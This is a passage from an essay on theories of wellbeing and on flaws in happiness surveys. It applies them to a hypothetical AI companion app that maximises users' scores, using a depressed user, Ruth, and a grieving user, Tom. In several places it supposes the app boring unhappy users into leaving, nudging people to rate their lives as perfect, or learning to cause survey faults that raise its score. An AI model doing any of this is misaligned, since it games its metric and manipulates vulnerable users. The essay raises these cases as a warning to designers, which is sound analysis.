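Using the repaired sum as an objective has further effects, which follow from Skow's equation although he doesn't discuss them. Suppose Ruth has the same wish, M is still 20, and help from the app would raise the score for her other desires from −6 to 6. Her wellbeing would rise from −4 to 4, a gain of 8. Someone who didn't want to be badly off would gain 12 from the same help. Helping Ruth would still count as a gain, but helping almost anybody else would count as a larger one, so her needs are likely to be outweighed.

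The app might instead try to relieve Ruth's self-loathing. If her other desires score −6, losing the wish to be badly off would lower her total from −4 to −6, because a partly satisfied desire would no longer count. If they score 6, losing the wish would raise her total from 4 to 6. Curing her self-loathing would therefore raise her score only if the rest of her life was already going well.

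## Would maximising pleasure or life satisfaction do better?

A hedonist can easily say whether Ruth would gain by losing her self-loathing. If it hurts, it is bad for her for as long as it hurts, whatever she wants and however the rest of her life is going. In Jeremy Bentham's version of hedonism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls the simplest, an experience counts for more the longer it lasts and the more intense it is. For a hedonist, then, a depressed person who has stopped wanting things is still badly off if she is in pain.

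Depression isn't always painful. The prisoners Frankl described hardly seemed to feel their punishments, and someone in that state might score zero for pleasure, higher than a man with a bad toothache. That ranking seems wrong, but it matters less in designing a machine than in philosophy. A system that maximises pleasure gains as much by taking someone from 0 to 5 as from −5 to 0, so it would still gain by helping the prisoner. Self-loathing that has stopped hurting is a harder problem, because a total of pleasure and pain doesn't include it.

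### Adding people up

Suppose that Ruth's self-loathing does hurt, and that the app can produce either of two outcomes for its ten users, scored on a scale where pleasure and pain balance at zero. In the first, nine users are at +2 and Ruth is at −8, for a total of 18 − 8 = 10. In the second, all ten are at +0.9, for a total of 9. A system that maximises the total picks the first. It counts Ruth's suffering in full, but the other nine users' extra pleasure outweighs it. With eight other users instead of nine, the totals would be 8 and 8.1, and the system would pick the second, so whether Ruth suffers depends on how many other people use the app.

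Averaging doesn't help when the group is fixed, since it only divides both totals by ten, but it makes a difference when the number of people can change. A hundred new users at +0.1 would double the total from 10 to 20 without doing anything for Ruth, but the average would fall from 1 to about 0.18. So a system that maximises the average can't make up for her low score by recruiting people whose lives are barely pleasant. But the average rises whenever anyone below it leaves. A man at +0.5 is doing all right, but he lowers the average of a group that averages 1, so the app could raise its score by boring him until he closes his account. If Ruth leaves, both the total and the average go up.

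A designer could give priority to people who are worse off, for instance by counting every point below zero double. Ruth's −8 then counts as −16, so the arrangement with nine contented users scores 2, against 9 for the equal one. Even a weight of 1.2 would reverse the choice. But any fixed weight only raises the number of contented people needed to outweigh her. With double weight, sixteen users at +2 are enough, and an app with a thousand users could easily have that many. Their total with Ruth is 32 − 16 = 16, while seventeen people at +0.9 total 15.3.

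Under a stricter rule, the app would consider only the worst-off person, so no number of contented users could outweigh Ruth. But a tiny improvement for her, from −8 to −7.9, would then take precedence over anything the app might do for other people. Someone at −7 would have to wait, even if the app could easily raise them to +5.

The remaining option is to set a floor of, say, −1 and have the system maximise the total only among arrangements that keep everyone above it. This rules out leaving Ruth at −8. But the floor gives no guidance if the system can't get everybody above it, which seems likely with a thousand users. Suppose the designer then tells the system to minimise the number of people below the floor. It will help users at −1.5 first, because they need only a little help, and leave Ruth until last because she needs the most.

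All these rules start from a single figure for each person, and the same problem can arise when that figure is calculated. Suppose Ruth spends fifteen waking hours a day at +0.5, watching television and chatting to the app, and one hour at −6, lying in bed and going over what is wrong with her. Her day comes to 7.5 − 6 = 1.5. On these figures she is not badly off, so neither priority nor a floor helps her. A floor for every hour would protect her, but it would also rule out going to the dentist, where people reasonably accept pain now to avoid more later.

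The Encyclopedia gives a stranger example of how mild pleasures add up. A soul waiting to be born can choose eighty years of very fulfilling human life or the life of an oyster, which feels some very faint pleasure and can live as long as the soul likes. On Bentham's view, the oyster's life is better if it is long enough. Many people say they would never choose it. John Stuart Mill answered that some pleasures are better in kind, so that no amount of the lower sort can match them, and that people who have experienced both can tell which is which. Critics have long replied that if a pleasure is better because it is noble, then its value depends on something besides pleasantness. An engineer would also have to decide which pleasures are noble before the system could count them.

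### Plugging Ruth in

The problem so far has been that other people's pleasure, or Ruth's own at other times, can outweigh her pain. Now suppose the system could give everyone unlimited pleasure. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they would most enjoy or value, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. The machine never breaks down, and people don't know they are on it. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a serious mistake, because people want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them, and they want to be a certain kind of person.

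On the machine, Ruth would seem to have friends who rang her and work she was proud of, and she would never think she was worthless. Hedonism implies that this would be a complete success. It implies the same about the electrodes in Bostrom's example, which produce pleasure without simulating a life. With electrodes, Ruth might feel wonderful while still believing that she was worthless.

One hedonist reply is that people may refuse the machine simply because they dislike change. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already on the machine and to say whether they would like to disconnect. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 54% wanted to leave. So did half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, but only 13% of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison.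 The groups were small, but if contact with reality mattered to everyone as much as Nozick supposed, more of the imagined prisoners and millionaires should have wanted to leave. The figure for prisoners is the most relevant to depression, since a depressed person may well see her own life as being like a prisoner's.

A later survey complicates this. In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2017) found that 29% of people would accept the machine, 53% would take a pill with a similar effect, and 89% would take a pill that improved their abilities instead of altering their experiences. So people don't seem to mind direct interference with the brain as such. This fits how most of us think about antidepressants. They change a person's feelings directly, but if they work well, she can also enjoy her actual friends and be upset when one moves away, whereas the machine would give her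 those feelings whether or not she had any friends.

Another reply is to imagine a better machine, whose users make genuine choices and meet each other in a shared virtual world. This makes plugging in more attractive, but it does so by restoring some of what Nozick said was missing. A related reply draws on externalism, the view that facts outside the mind help determine what a mental state is about. On this view, writing a novel and merely seeming to write one are different experiences, even if nobody could tell them apart from the inside. The Encyclopedia answers that if the outside world can change someone's experience without her being able to notice, it might as well affect the value of the experience directly, which a hedonist can't accept.

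The Encyclopedia argues that hedonists should admit that using the machine seems like a mistake, then explain why it would seem so even if hedonism were true. People who consciously chase pleasure tend to miss it, because they can't lose themselves in a game while checking how much they are enjoying it. They get more pleasure if they believe that a game or a novel matters for its own sake. So hedonism can explain why people value real achievement so firmly without conceding that achievement benefits them apart from the pleasure it brings.

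This is a decent explanation of a human intuition, and the Encyclopedia is right that philosophers often dismiss hedonism too quickly. But the explanation doesn't protect against a system that maximises pleasure, because the software isn't trying to enjoy a game and loses nothing by aiming at pleasure directly. A hedonist who gives this reply has to accept that plugging Ruth in would be a success. The hedonist can add that the machine might be better than the alternatives for someone in terrible and untreatable pain, and many non-hedonists would agree. They disagree about cases in which Ruth could recover. The system would choose the machine over her recovery whenever the machine produced slightly more pleasure.

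### Satisfied with very little

Life satisfaction seems to avoid some of this by letting people judge their own lives. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant describes a struggling artist, poor, rejected and miserable, who still judges that painting is a better life than accountancy would be. A hedonist must say the artist is wrong if accountancy would bring more happiness. On a life-satisfaction theory, the artist is right, because wellbeing is a person's own judgement of how her life is going overall. This reflects what Plant calls subjectivism, the idea that you decide what makes your life go well.

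The life-satisfaction theory doesn't avoid the experience machine as easily as its supporters have told Plant, because a machine that can produce any experience can also produce the judgement that life is going perfectly. The theory also has trouble with people who expect too little. Suppose Ruth is miserable most days, sees nobody and is bored at work, but rates her life at 8 because she thinks this is about all she deserves. She is badly off according to hedonism, but doing well according to the plain form of the life-satisfaction theory.

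Philosophers and economists call a version of this problem adaptive preferences. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. His preference changes without his noticing because wanting what he can't have is uncomfortable, not because he has learned anything about the grapes. Elster contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics recommended, which he regards as more respectable.

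Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987). He argues that people deprived for a long time, such as landless labourers and wives under their husbands' control, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. A measure based on their pleasure or desires will then understate how badly off they are. This counts against hedonism too, since on Sen's account adaptation can change how people feel as well as what they say. The objection would apply to the contented labourer but not to the struggling artist.

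Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes two Indian women who had adapted in this way. Vasanti stayed for years with a violent husband. She found the abuse painful but thought it was part of a woman's lot, and didn't see it as a violation of her rights. Jayamma carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and didn't protest, because she saw that as the way things were. Nussbaum concludes that a government should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not just by whether they are content.

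Adaptation is not always a mistake. Someone who loses the use of his legs may be miserable for a year and then report that his life is about as good as before. He has adapted to worse circumstances, but he may also have found new things to enjoy, and it would be presumptuous to mark down his score. Ruth differs from both him and Jayamma because her circumstances need not be poor at all. She has lowered her standard to fit her opinion of herself, so a researcher who looked for adaptive preferences by checking incomes and housing would miss her.

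### Informed and autonomous satisfaction

L. W. Sumner, whom Plant describes as perhaps the leading defender of life-satisfaction theories, tries to deal with such cases by requiring that satisfaction be authentic, meaning informed and autonomous. On his view, if someone would stop being satisfied on learning some further fact, her satisfaction is not informed and her life is not really going well. Sumner's example is a person who is happily unaware that her partner is unfaithful. Satisfaction is autonomous, roughly, if the person formed her view in the normal way, without manipulation.

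This handles some versions of Ruth's 8. If the app spent a year persuading her to expect little, her 8 fails the autonomy condition and doesn't count. If she is satisfied with having no friends because she believes nobody likes her, but three people at work would love to see more of her, her 8 may fail the information condition, since she would want more from her life if she knew.

But depression can keep people from believing what their evidence supports. Hildebrand (2024), in *Depression, judgment, and belief*, discusses people who sincerely assert bad things about themselves because they are depressed, while also judging that their evidence overall supports the opposite. Ruth might agree that her colleagues seem to like her, that her work is good and that she has never done anything very terrible, and still say that she is worthless. She already has the relevant information, so giving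 her more wouldn't help, and her 8 would seem to pass Sumner's first condition.

The second condition depends on what the "normal way" of forming a view includes. Nobody has manipulated her. It seems reasonable to count severe depression as an abnormal influence, much like a manipulator. It is less obvious that anything abnormal has influenced someone who isn't depressed and has thought badly of herself since she was nine. Her parents may have taught her to, but most people get their standards from their parents, including the standards they are glad to have.

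A designer can also use Sumner's conditions to decide which scores to discard, but they offer less guidance on what to replace them with. If Ruth's 8 is not authentic, it isn't clear whether the system should record a 2, a 5 or a blank.

### Is satisfaction just another desire?

Plant thinks that life-satisfaction theories are a kind of desire theory. He uses Derek Parfit's distinction between local and global desires. A global desire is about one's life as a whole, or some part of it considered as a whole. Wanting this morning's dose of a drug is a local desire, while wanting not to live as an addict is a global one. A theory that counts only global desires can therefore say that Parfit's addict is worse off, even though he gets his dose every day. Plant sees no way for people to judge their lives overall except by comparing how their lives are going with how they want them to go. If he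 is right, being satisfied with one's life is the same as having one's global desires satisfied.

The philosopher Dan Haybron had distinguished life satisfaction from desire satisfaction because being satisfied is a state of mind and getting what you want is a state of the world. If you want there to be cheese on the moon, and somebody puts it there without telling you, your desire is satisfied but you are no more satisfied than before. Plant replies that either theory can be purely about states of mind or can also depend on the world. Heathwood has defended a desire theory on which you need only believe you are getting what you want, while Sumner requires life satisfaction to be based on the truth.

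That seems a fair answer to Haybron, but Ruth's 8 raises a different doubt. She may want friends and a better job as much as anybody, but she judges her life against what she thinks she deserves, not what she wants. Her satisfaction is high while her global desires are frustrated, so the two theories imply different levels of wellbeing. Plant could reply that Ruth has judged only whether her life is good enough, not how well it is going, as he does to another of Haybron's objections, that people may be satisfied with a life they regard as going badly. But on subjectivism she is supposed to choose the standard. Plant himself says that a subjectivist couldn't stop someone from rating his life as perfect because two is a prime number, which is hardly a desire about how his life should go.

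If Plant is right after all, life satisfaction has some of the same problems as desires. If Ruth has given up wanting friends, or wants a bad life as a punishment, her global desires are satisfied and her life satisfaction score of 8 stands.

Plant's main objection to subjectivism, which he calls automaximisation, doesn't depend on this identity. If a person is the authority on how her life is going, she can decide that it is going as well as possible, and then it is. The same reasoning applies to low ratings. If Ruth had a good job, kind friends and plenty of fun, but rated her life at 0 because she was disgusted with herself, subjectivism would imply that her life was going terribly. Requiring her to be logical and well informed wouldn't change that, since she might have no false beliefs about her job or friends.

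Researchers normally study what makes people satisfied, such as health or income, so that governments can provide more of it. Plant points out that a subjectivist should be just as pleased if someone encouraged people to judge that their lives were already perfect. In practice, this objection matters more for software than for people because, unlike a government, an app that talks to each of its users every evening is well placed to encourage such judgments.

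The survey question is still useful, though consulting the answers is different from having an AI optimise them. Plant notes that the question takes about thirty seconds to answer, compared with forty minutes for a detailed reconstruction of the previous day, and that it lets people judge by their own standards. He expects the answers to contain a lot of information about wellbeing, whatever wellbeing turns out to be.

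### Who writes the list?

On an objective-list theory, certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, so Ruth's low standards don't affect the assessment of her life. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* lists success, friendship, knowledge, virtuous behaviour and health as the classic items. If Ruth is lonely, ill and stuck in a job that bores her, her life is going badly despite her score of 8. Tully suggests that such a theory might also do better with Frankl's prisoners, who lacked most or all of the good things in life and had many of the bad ones, whatever they felt or wanted.

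The obvious objection is that this is élitist, because someone else tells Ruth what is good for her. One compromise is a hybrid theory, on which friendship benefits people only when they also enjoy it or want it. But a depressed man with anhedonia, who feels nothing when his friends visit every day, would then get no benefit from them, and the theory would lose its advantage in the cases that made it attractive. Another option is to add autonomy to the list, so that living by one's own informed decisions is itself a good. The Encyclopedia also points out that a theory of wellbeing doesn't by itself license interference. One can think Ruth is wrong about what is good for her and still think nobody may overrule her. A maximiser wouldn't draw that distinction unless somebody built it in.

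Somebody also has to write the list. The Encyclopedia says that philosophers can rely only on reflective judgement to do this, and that the same is true of defending hedonism and desire theories. Some defend a list by appeal to human nature, others by appeal to basic needs. At a company, the writers would in practice be a group of employees, the users if the company held a vote, or whoever labels the training data. They would also have to weight the items, so that the system can calculate how much friendship makes up for a given amount of ill health.

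Omissions would do more harm in a maximiser's list than in a philosopher's, which colleagues can correct. The system has no reason to protect anything left off its list and may use it up to get more of what is on it. Self-respect could easily be left out. It isn't among the classic items above, or among the five elements that the psychologist Martin Seligman has proposed as the concern of his field: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Health presumably covers depression, but it covers Ruth's opinion of herself only if the list's author regards that opinion as an illness. Philosophers have also written much more about what makes life go well than about what makes it go badly, so a designer who copied a list from the literature might get one with no bad things on it.

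So Ruth's situation can count as bad on an objective list even though it doesn't on a measure of life satisfaction, but only if the list's author has thought of people like her. An author who has might then make a different mistake and list every painful feeling as bad.

### Feelings that a good system would leave alone

Consider another user, Tom, whose father died in March. A week before, Tom had snapped at him on the phone and hadn't rung back to apologise. He cries most evenings and feels guilty about the call. A system that maximised pleasure would get rid of the grief and the guilt as soon as it could easily do so. Tom would probably be horrified. He might say that not missing his father would be a kind of betrayal, and that he ought to feel bad about the call because he behaved badly.

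Grief and guilt can be fitting responses to what has happened, in the way that fear is a fitting response to a bear but not to a moth. A system that made Tom indifferent would make him happier, but he would no longer recognise something that warrants these feelings. A hedonist can agree that some painful feelings are useful, since guilt may prevent worse behaviour and grief is perhaps an unavoidable part of attachment, but she has to say that they would be better still if they had the same benefits without hurting.

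The claim that depression can also be fitting is more controversial. In *Melancholic epistemology* (1990), Graham distinguishes depression that is about something from depression that isn't, and argues that the first kind can be justified or unjustified. He criticises the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's attempt to show that depressive reasoning is necessarily illogical and distorted. A refugee who has lost her home and most of her family may be depressed about those losses, and it would be odd to tell her that she had made an error. Graham even thinks that someone who stayed immune to depression in such circumstances would be self-deceived, confused or otherwise impaired.

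The further claim goes too far. Someone can understand how terrible her situation is, and be frightened and heartbroken, and still be able to get out of bed. Depression is also harmful whether or not it is justified. *Cognitive impairment in depression* (Rock et al., 2014) pooled earlier studies and found moderate deficits in memory, attention and the ability to plan and control one's thinking. So even if the refugee's depression is an accurate response to what has happened, it may make it harder for her to judge what she can do next.

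Some philosophers say that a proportionate response to terrible events isn't depression. American psychiatry's diagnostic manual was once slightly closer to this view, because it excluded from the diagnosis most people whose symptoms followed a recent bereavement. The 2013 edition dropped that exclusion, and its criteria don't require symptoms to be out of proportion to events.

### Is depression good for solving problems?

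A feeling might be useful without being fitting. *The bright side of being blue* (Andrews and Thomson, 2009) proposes that depression evolved as a response to complex problems, and that its function is to keep people analysing those problems without interruption. Typical examples are social dilemmas with no clear solution, such as what to do about an unfaithful partner on whom one also depends. On this account, a depressed woman thinks about the problem for weeks, and her loss of interest in everything else keeps her from being distracted. Once she has found a way to deal with the problem, the depression should lift on its own. If that is right, an app that cheered her up in the second week would interrupt her analysis.

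In *Is depression an evolutionary adaptation* (2009), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne objected that the proposal doesn't weigh the harms of depression against its benefits. Those harms include suicide, and for our ancestors they would have included losing interest in food and sex. Coyne gives the joking example of a *Homo erectus* who lies in his cave brooding about whether his mate has been unfaithful, and doesn't eat, sleep or hunt. Natural selection would favour the brooding only if the benefits of the solutions it produced outweighed these harms.

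Sevcikova, Maslej and colleagues, including Andrews, tested the idea more directly in *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* (2020). They followed 85 patients with moderate to severe depression in a Czech psychiatric hospital and 49 healthy people for sixteen weeks. They scored participants from 3 to 12 on each of two kinds of thinking. Causal analysis means trying to understand why a problem arose, and problem-solving analysis means looking for ways to deal with it.

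The depressed patients reported more problems than the healthy group, about five each against one or two, and more complex ones, as the hypothesis predicts. They also thought more about why things had gone wrong (causal analysis), scoring 8.3 against 5.8 in the first week. But the groups thought about equally about what to do (problem-solving analysis), scoring 6.7 and 6.6.

Patients who did more problem-solving analysis in the first week tended to have a larger fall in symptoms by the fifth. This is the best evidence in the study for the hypothesis, but it wasn't statistically significant once the researchers included outliers. Neither kind of analysis made patients' problems seem less complex later on. Having simpler problems to begin with predicted recovery, but problem-solving analysis did not. By the fifth week only 16 of the 67 patients still in the study were in remission. All of them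 were receiving medication and other treatment, which the researchers did not control for, so the study can't show what untreated depression does.

Other research counts more directly against the functional claim. *In the here and now*, a study of people who met the criteria for clinical depression, cites earlier findings that depressed people are less skilful than others at solving problems with other people and have more trouble making decisions about them. Depression is supposed to have evolved to solve these very problems. A defender of Andrews and Thomson could say, perhaps rightly, that the depressed people in such studies had harder problems or were still working through them. But the evidence so far gives a designer very little reason to leave someone depressed in the hope that she will think her way out of it.

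The case for milder low moods is stronger. Tully mentions several theories on which the main function of depression is to make a creature give up desires that are not in its interest. A few weeks of gloom might well help someone abandon a career that is never going to work out, but the gloom would not need to last two years or affect how food tastes to do that.

None of these theories would show that depressed people are doing well. As Tully holds, depression can be useful, or even merited, and still be a terrible state to be in. The pain of a broken leg is useful because it stops people from walking on the leg, but having a broken leg is still bad. A carer who knows this will ask what the pain is about before removing it, but won't conclude that the patient is fine.

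### Telling Tom from Ruth

Tom and Ruth may both enter 2 on a nightly mood rating, but a good friend could tell them apart fairly easily.

Tom feels bad about particular things, missing his father and regretting one phone call, whereas Ruth's verdict is about herself as a whole. If the app asked her what she had done wrong, she might give an example, but if someone showed her that it was mistaken, she would find another. People who criticise themselves honestly can discover that they weren't to blame, so a useful test is whether the judgement would change if the facts did. Tom would probably feel a bit better if his sister told him that their father had laughed about the call and forgotten it within the hour. The people Hildebrand describes already accept the reassuring facts and still condemn themselves.

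Their feelings also lead to different actions. Guilt about the call might make Tom ring his mother more often. Ruth's self-loathing, if it does anything, makes her turn down invitations and promotions because she thinks she shouldn't have them. She also doesn't apply the same standard to other people. Tom would think badly of, but forgive, a friend who had been rude to a dying man, but Ruth would never call a friend worthless for the things she holds against herself.

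Grief and depression also differ in how far the feeling spreads. People in mourning often laugh at a story about the person who died and enjoy the food at the funeral, while people with anhedonia don't find the story funny and get little pleasure from the food. Kay Redfield Jamison, a clinical psychologist who has written about her own grief and depression, says that even in the worst of her grief she had some sense that it would lift, but that she had no such faith during her months of depression. Duration also helps to distinguish them, but less precisely, since Tom may reasonably be sad about his father for years, while two weeks of severe depression are already an emergency for some people.

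These tests are rough, and nobody should use them to diagnose anyone. They can also disagree. Like Tom's grief, the refugee's depression is about something real and in proportion to it, but she also can't imagine it ending and has lost interest in everything, which suggests depression. Both readings are right, because whether a feeling is fitting is a separate question from whether the person needs help. Her feeling is fitting, and she also needs help.

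Ruth's self-criticism can also be partly justified. Suppose she forgot her sister's birthday and tells the app that this proves she is worthless. She was careless and hurt her sister, so she is right to feel bad and ought to apologise, but her conclusion is absurd. Software trained to lift her mood would tell her not to worry about the birthday, while software trained to keep her satisfied might agree that this is simply what she is like. A friend would tell her to ring her sister, then ask why forgetting one birthday would make her worthless.

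## How can happiness scores change when feelings do not?

The companion app's average rose from 6.1 to 6.8 in a year. That could have happened even if nobody felt better and nobody cheated. The company might have moved the question to a different point in the evening's chat, the unhappiest users might have stopped answering it, or people might have come to mean something else by a 7. Researchers have studied such faults for decades, mostly because they spoil survey results. An app that learns whatever raises the score could also learn to cause them.

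### What comes just before the question

In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, Deaton (2012) worked out why a national happiness figure had jumped for no apparent reason. From January 2008, the polling company Gallup telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day. Interviewers asked them to imagine a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life for them, and say which rung they were on. This question, the Cantril ladder, is a common alternative to asking about life satisfaction.

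The average fell sharply in late 2008, as expected in a financial crisis. But by the spring of 2009 it had more than recovered, while unemployment was still rising. The biggest jump in three years came on 6 April 2009. The main events that day included an earthquake in Italy and a country music award for a former *American Idol* winner, and offer no obvious explanation for the jump. Deaton notes that a real improvement of that size would have required national income per head to more than double.

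The cause was the questionnaire. Because 2008 was an election year, interviewers had been asking political questions immediately before the ladder. In January 2009 Gallup randomly assigned half its respondents to keep answering the political questions first and the other half to begin with the ladder. Those who answered the political questions first placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower. This gap was as large as the whole fall in the average during 2008, and Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to produce the same effect. On 6 April Gallup added a question between the political questions and the ladder, asking whether people were satisfied with their personal life today. The gap shrank to less than 0.1 of a rung, and the national average rose sharply.

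Gallup says only that political questions may make people rate their lives "slightly more negatively", which seems to understate the effect. After Deaton corrected the figures, Americans' life ratings at the end of 2010 were still below their January 2008 level, although the raw average suggested they had recovered.

Deaton suggests that people dislike politicians so much that thinking about them lowers their opinion of their own lives. He draws on earlier psychological research to explain that people don't keep a stable rating of their lives. They form a judgement when asked, and whatever is already on their minds affects it. The effect can last. About sixteen questions after the ladder, people who were asked about politics first were still 3.6 percentage points less likely to say they were satisfied with their standard of living.

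Reports of the previous day's feelings changed much less. The political questions made no significant difference to how many people said they had smiled, enjoyed themselves or felt happy, and they raised reports of stress by only 1.7 percentage points. But the mood questions came even later in the interview, so the effect may have worn off by then. The result therefore doesn't show that a mood rating would be safer than a life rating for the app, whose mood question comes straight after a conversation.

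The wording of a question can also affect what people think about when they answer. Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) reached the finding in their title, *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, by analysing the words with which 1,581 British adults responded to the ladder. Picturing people on higher and lower rungs probably leads respondents to compare themselves with others. When a survey changes its wording, it can be hard to work out what the scores would have been without the change. A Japanese survey has measured life satisfaction since 1958 but has altered its question several times, and de Jonge and Kamesaka describe three attempts to recover a single trend from it, which came to different conclusions.

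### One person's 7 and another's

Even with a fixed question, two people who feel the same may choose different numbers. White (2015), in *The Problems with Measuring and Using Happiness for Policy Purposes*, points out that it isn't clear what the ends of a scale mean. A score of 0 could mean no happiness or abject misery. Because of the same ambiguity, a man with anhedonia who feels nothing and a woman in agony might both enter 0, each answering correctly as they understand the question.

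In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) measured differences in how people use rating scales by asking questions that have the same answer for everyone. About 3,350 online workers rated their own wellbeing on sliders from 0 to 100 and answered 18 calibration questions, some of which were about simple images, such as how dark a circle was. People who rated the images higher also tended to rate their own lives higher. A person's happiness presumably has little to do with the darkness of a circle, so part of the difference in their happiness scores must come from how they use sliders.

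The researchers found that two numbers describe most of a person's answering habits. The shift moves all their answers up or down, and the stretch determines how much of the scale they use. Suppose Ruth's and Tom's actual happiness falls by 20 points each, but Tom uses the full scale and Ruth only half of it. His score drops by 20 and hers by 10, so an app that checks for sudden drops is more likely to flag his.

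Differences in how people use the scale matter more for some research questions than for others. Adjusting for them barely changed the relationship between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age and income, although it changed several results for anxiety. The effect was largest for inequality, where the variance in wellbeing between people fell by more than half after Benjamin and colleagues removed both differences in scale use and random errors in answering. The sample wasn't representative, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere.

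In an older method, people rate imaginary characters in short descriptions called anchoring vignettes, and researchers use those ratings to put everyone's answers on a common scale. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* applies this method to older people in ten European countries and attributes much of the raw difference in their answers to how they use the scale. Critics object that people fill in missing details from their own lives, or differ in how much they sympathise with the character.

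Vignettes have another weakness in Ruth's case, because she judges herself by a harsher standard than she would ever apply to a friend. If she reads about a stranger with her job, friends and mistakes, she may well give the stranger an 8. Statisticians would then conclude that she rates generously and lower her own rating, which would be wrong if she is harsh only about herself. Rating circles wouldn't reveal the double standard either.

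### When the standard moves

The same person can also change what she means by a number. Health researchers call this response shift, and economists often call it scale norming or rescaling. If Ruth enters 5 in both 2024 and 2026, she may feel the same, or both her feelings and her idea of a 5 may have changed.

One way to find out is to ask her in 2026 how satisfied she was in 2024. Suppose she now says 7. Both this 7 and her current 5 are on her 2026 scale, so if she remembers correctly, her satisfaction has fallen by two points even though her recorded score did not change. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Prati and Senik (2026) use this comparison, allowing for memory errors, to correct series of national scores. They assembled American data from 1959 to 2008, when people grew much richer but did not report much more satisfaction. In the corrected series, satisfaction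 rises substantially, and how closely it follows income per head depends on their assumptions.

Their method also detects falls in happiness that the raw scores miss. Average life satisfaction in Ukraine was the same in 2023 as in 2018, but the corrected index shows that the Russian invasion had a large negative effect. Scores around the world were surprisingly flat in 2020, when more than half the world's population was under lockdown. Prati and Senik conclude that people became less happy that year, but their idea of a good life also shrank, so their scores barely changed. Depression could have the same effect. A woman who has stopped expecting to see friends or enjoy her weekends may give a bad month the same 6 that she once gave a fairly good one.

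The correction relies on people's memories of how they used to feel. Richard Easterlin, who first described the flat trend, thought that people reconstruct the past from their circumstances. Someone who earned less ten years ago assumes that she was less happy then. On his view, she has got used to the extra money and feels no better than before. Prati and Senik accept that existing data can't distinguish people who feel better but rate their happiness more strictly from people who have become harder to satisfy, and they don't estimate how much each contributes.

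The researchers do have some supporting evidence. Most respondents report some change in what they mean by 0 and 10. Life events also explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in individual happiness when the researchers use the corrected index. But someone who has just lost her job may remember last year as better than it was. Such errors would strengthen the link between life events and the index without making the index more accurate.

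The man who lost the use of his legs later rated his life about as highly as before. Some of his apparent recovery might be due to rescaling, which means his score rose partly because he now grades his life differently. But nobody could tell this from the score alone, and it would be unfair to assume it.

### Who answers, and how often

A score can also rise because different people are answering. Older Americans generally rated their lives more highly in Deaton's data, so if interviewers reached more pensioners one year, the national average would go up. Pollsters can correct for age because they know roughly how many pensioners there are, but they don't know how miserable the people who hung up were, so they can't correct for misery in the same way.

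This problem is worse for an app, because depression can take away the energy to answer. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 users would enter 7 and the other 100 would enter 2, for an average of 6.5. If half of the unhappy users stop answering, the average of the remaining 950 is about 6.7, even though nobody feels any different. The users who stopped answering may still open the app every evening. Tracking only people who answered at both the beginning and the end of the year avoids this rise, but it leaves out the 50 who stopped.

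Gallup drew a new random sample every day, whereas the app asks the same people every night. Answering a question repeatedly can change how people answer it, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. Ruth may remember that she entered 6 yesterday and enter it again unless something has happened. She may get bored and tap wherever her thumb is. If low scores bring up three more questions about what is wrong, she may learn to avoid them by entering 6. Being asked every night might also make her notice her moods more, in which case her feelings would really have changed.

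The company could test for this by having a random group of new users start answering a few months after the others. It could then compare people answering for the first time with people answering for the hundredth time on the same evening. If the two groups' scores differ, and roughly equal shares of each group have dropped out, the most likely reason is the repeated questioning.

### Half very unhappy, half very happy

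These faults all concern the answers people give. Even if everyone used words in the same way and answered honestly, another problem would remain, because someone would still have to turn the words into numbers.

Suppose half the people in group A say they are "very unhappy" and half say they are "very happy", while everyone in group B chooses the middle answer. If the three answers score 0, 1 and 2, both groups average 1. If they score 0, 1 and 3, group A averages 1.5 and group B still averages 1. If they score 0, 1 and 1.5, group A averages only 0.75. All three scales put the answers in the right order, and nothing in the answers shows which scale is correct. Whoever chooses the scale therefore decides whether it is acceptable for half of a group to be very unhappy if the other half is very happy.

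Suppose half of group A is "very happy" and half is "very unhappy", while everyone in group B is in the middle. A's average minus B's is half the difference between the upper step, from the middle to "very happy", and the lower step, from "very unhappy" to the middle. A therefore has the higher average whenever the upper step is larger. The order of the categories would be enough to rank the averages only if one group had at least as large a share of people above every dividing line. Neither group does, because B has a larger share above "very unhappy" and A has a larger share above the middle.

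In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that this problem affects almost all comparisons of average happiness. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected the conditions under which the order of the answers alone would show which group is happier on average. Economists often use a statistical model instead, which assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and that the answers divide the curve into bands. Bond and Lang show that the model doesn't help unless the two curves have exactly the same spread.

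Suppose one group has an average happiness of 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and another has an average of 1 with a standard deviation of 1. The second group seems happier. Now suppose we replace each person's happiness H with e^H, which keeps everyone in the same order but stretches the top of the scale. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average of e^H is e^(μ + σ²/2). The first group now averages e², or about 7.4, and the second e^1.5, or about 4.5, so the first seems happier. Both scales fit the survey answers equally well. Stretching the top of the scale raises the more unequal group's average relative to the other's, and stretching the bottom lowers it.

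### How uneven are the steps?

One reply is to compare medians instead of averages. The median is the answer of the person in the middle of the ranking, and renumbering the answers without changing their order leaves the same person in the middle. *Analyzing Subjective Well-Being Data with Misclassification* (2019) points out that the mean and median are equal in the usual models, so researchers can keep their earlier estimates and read them as statements about medians.

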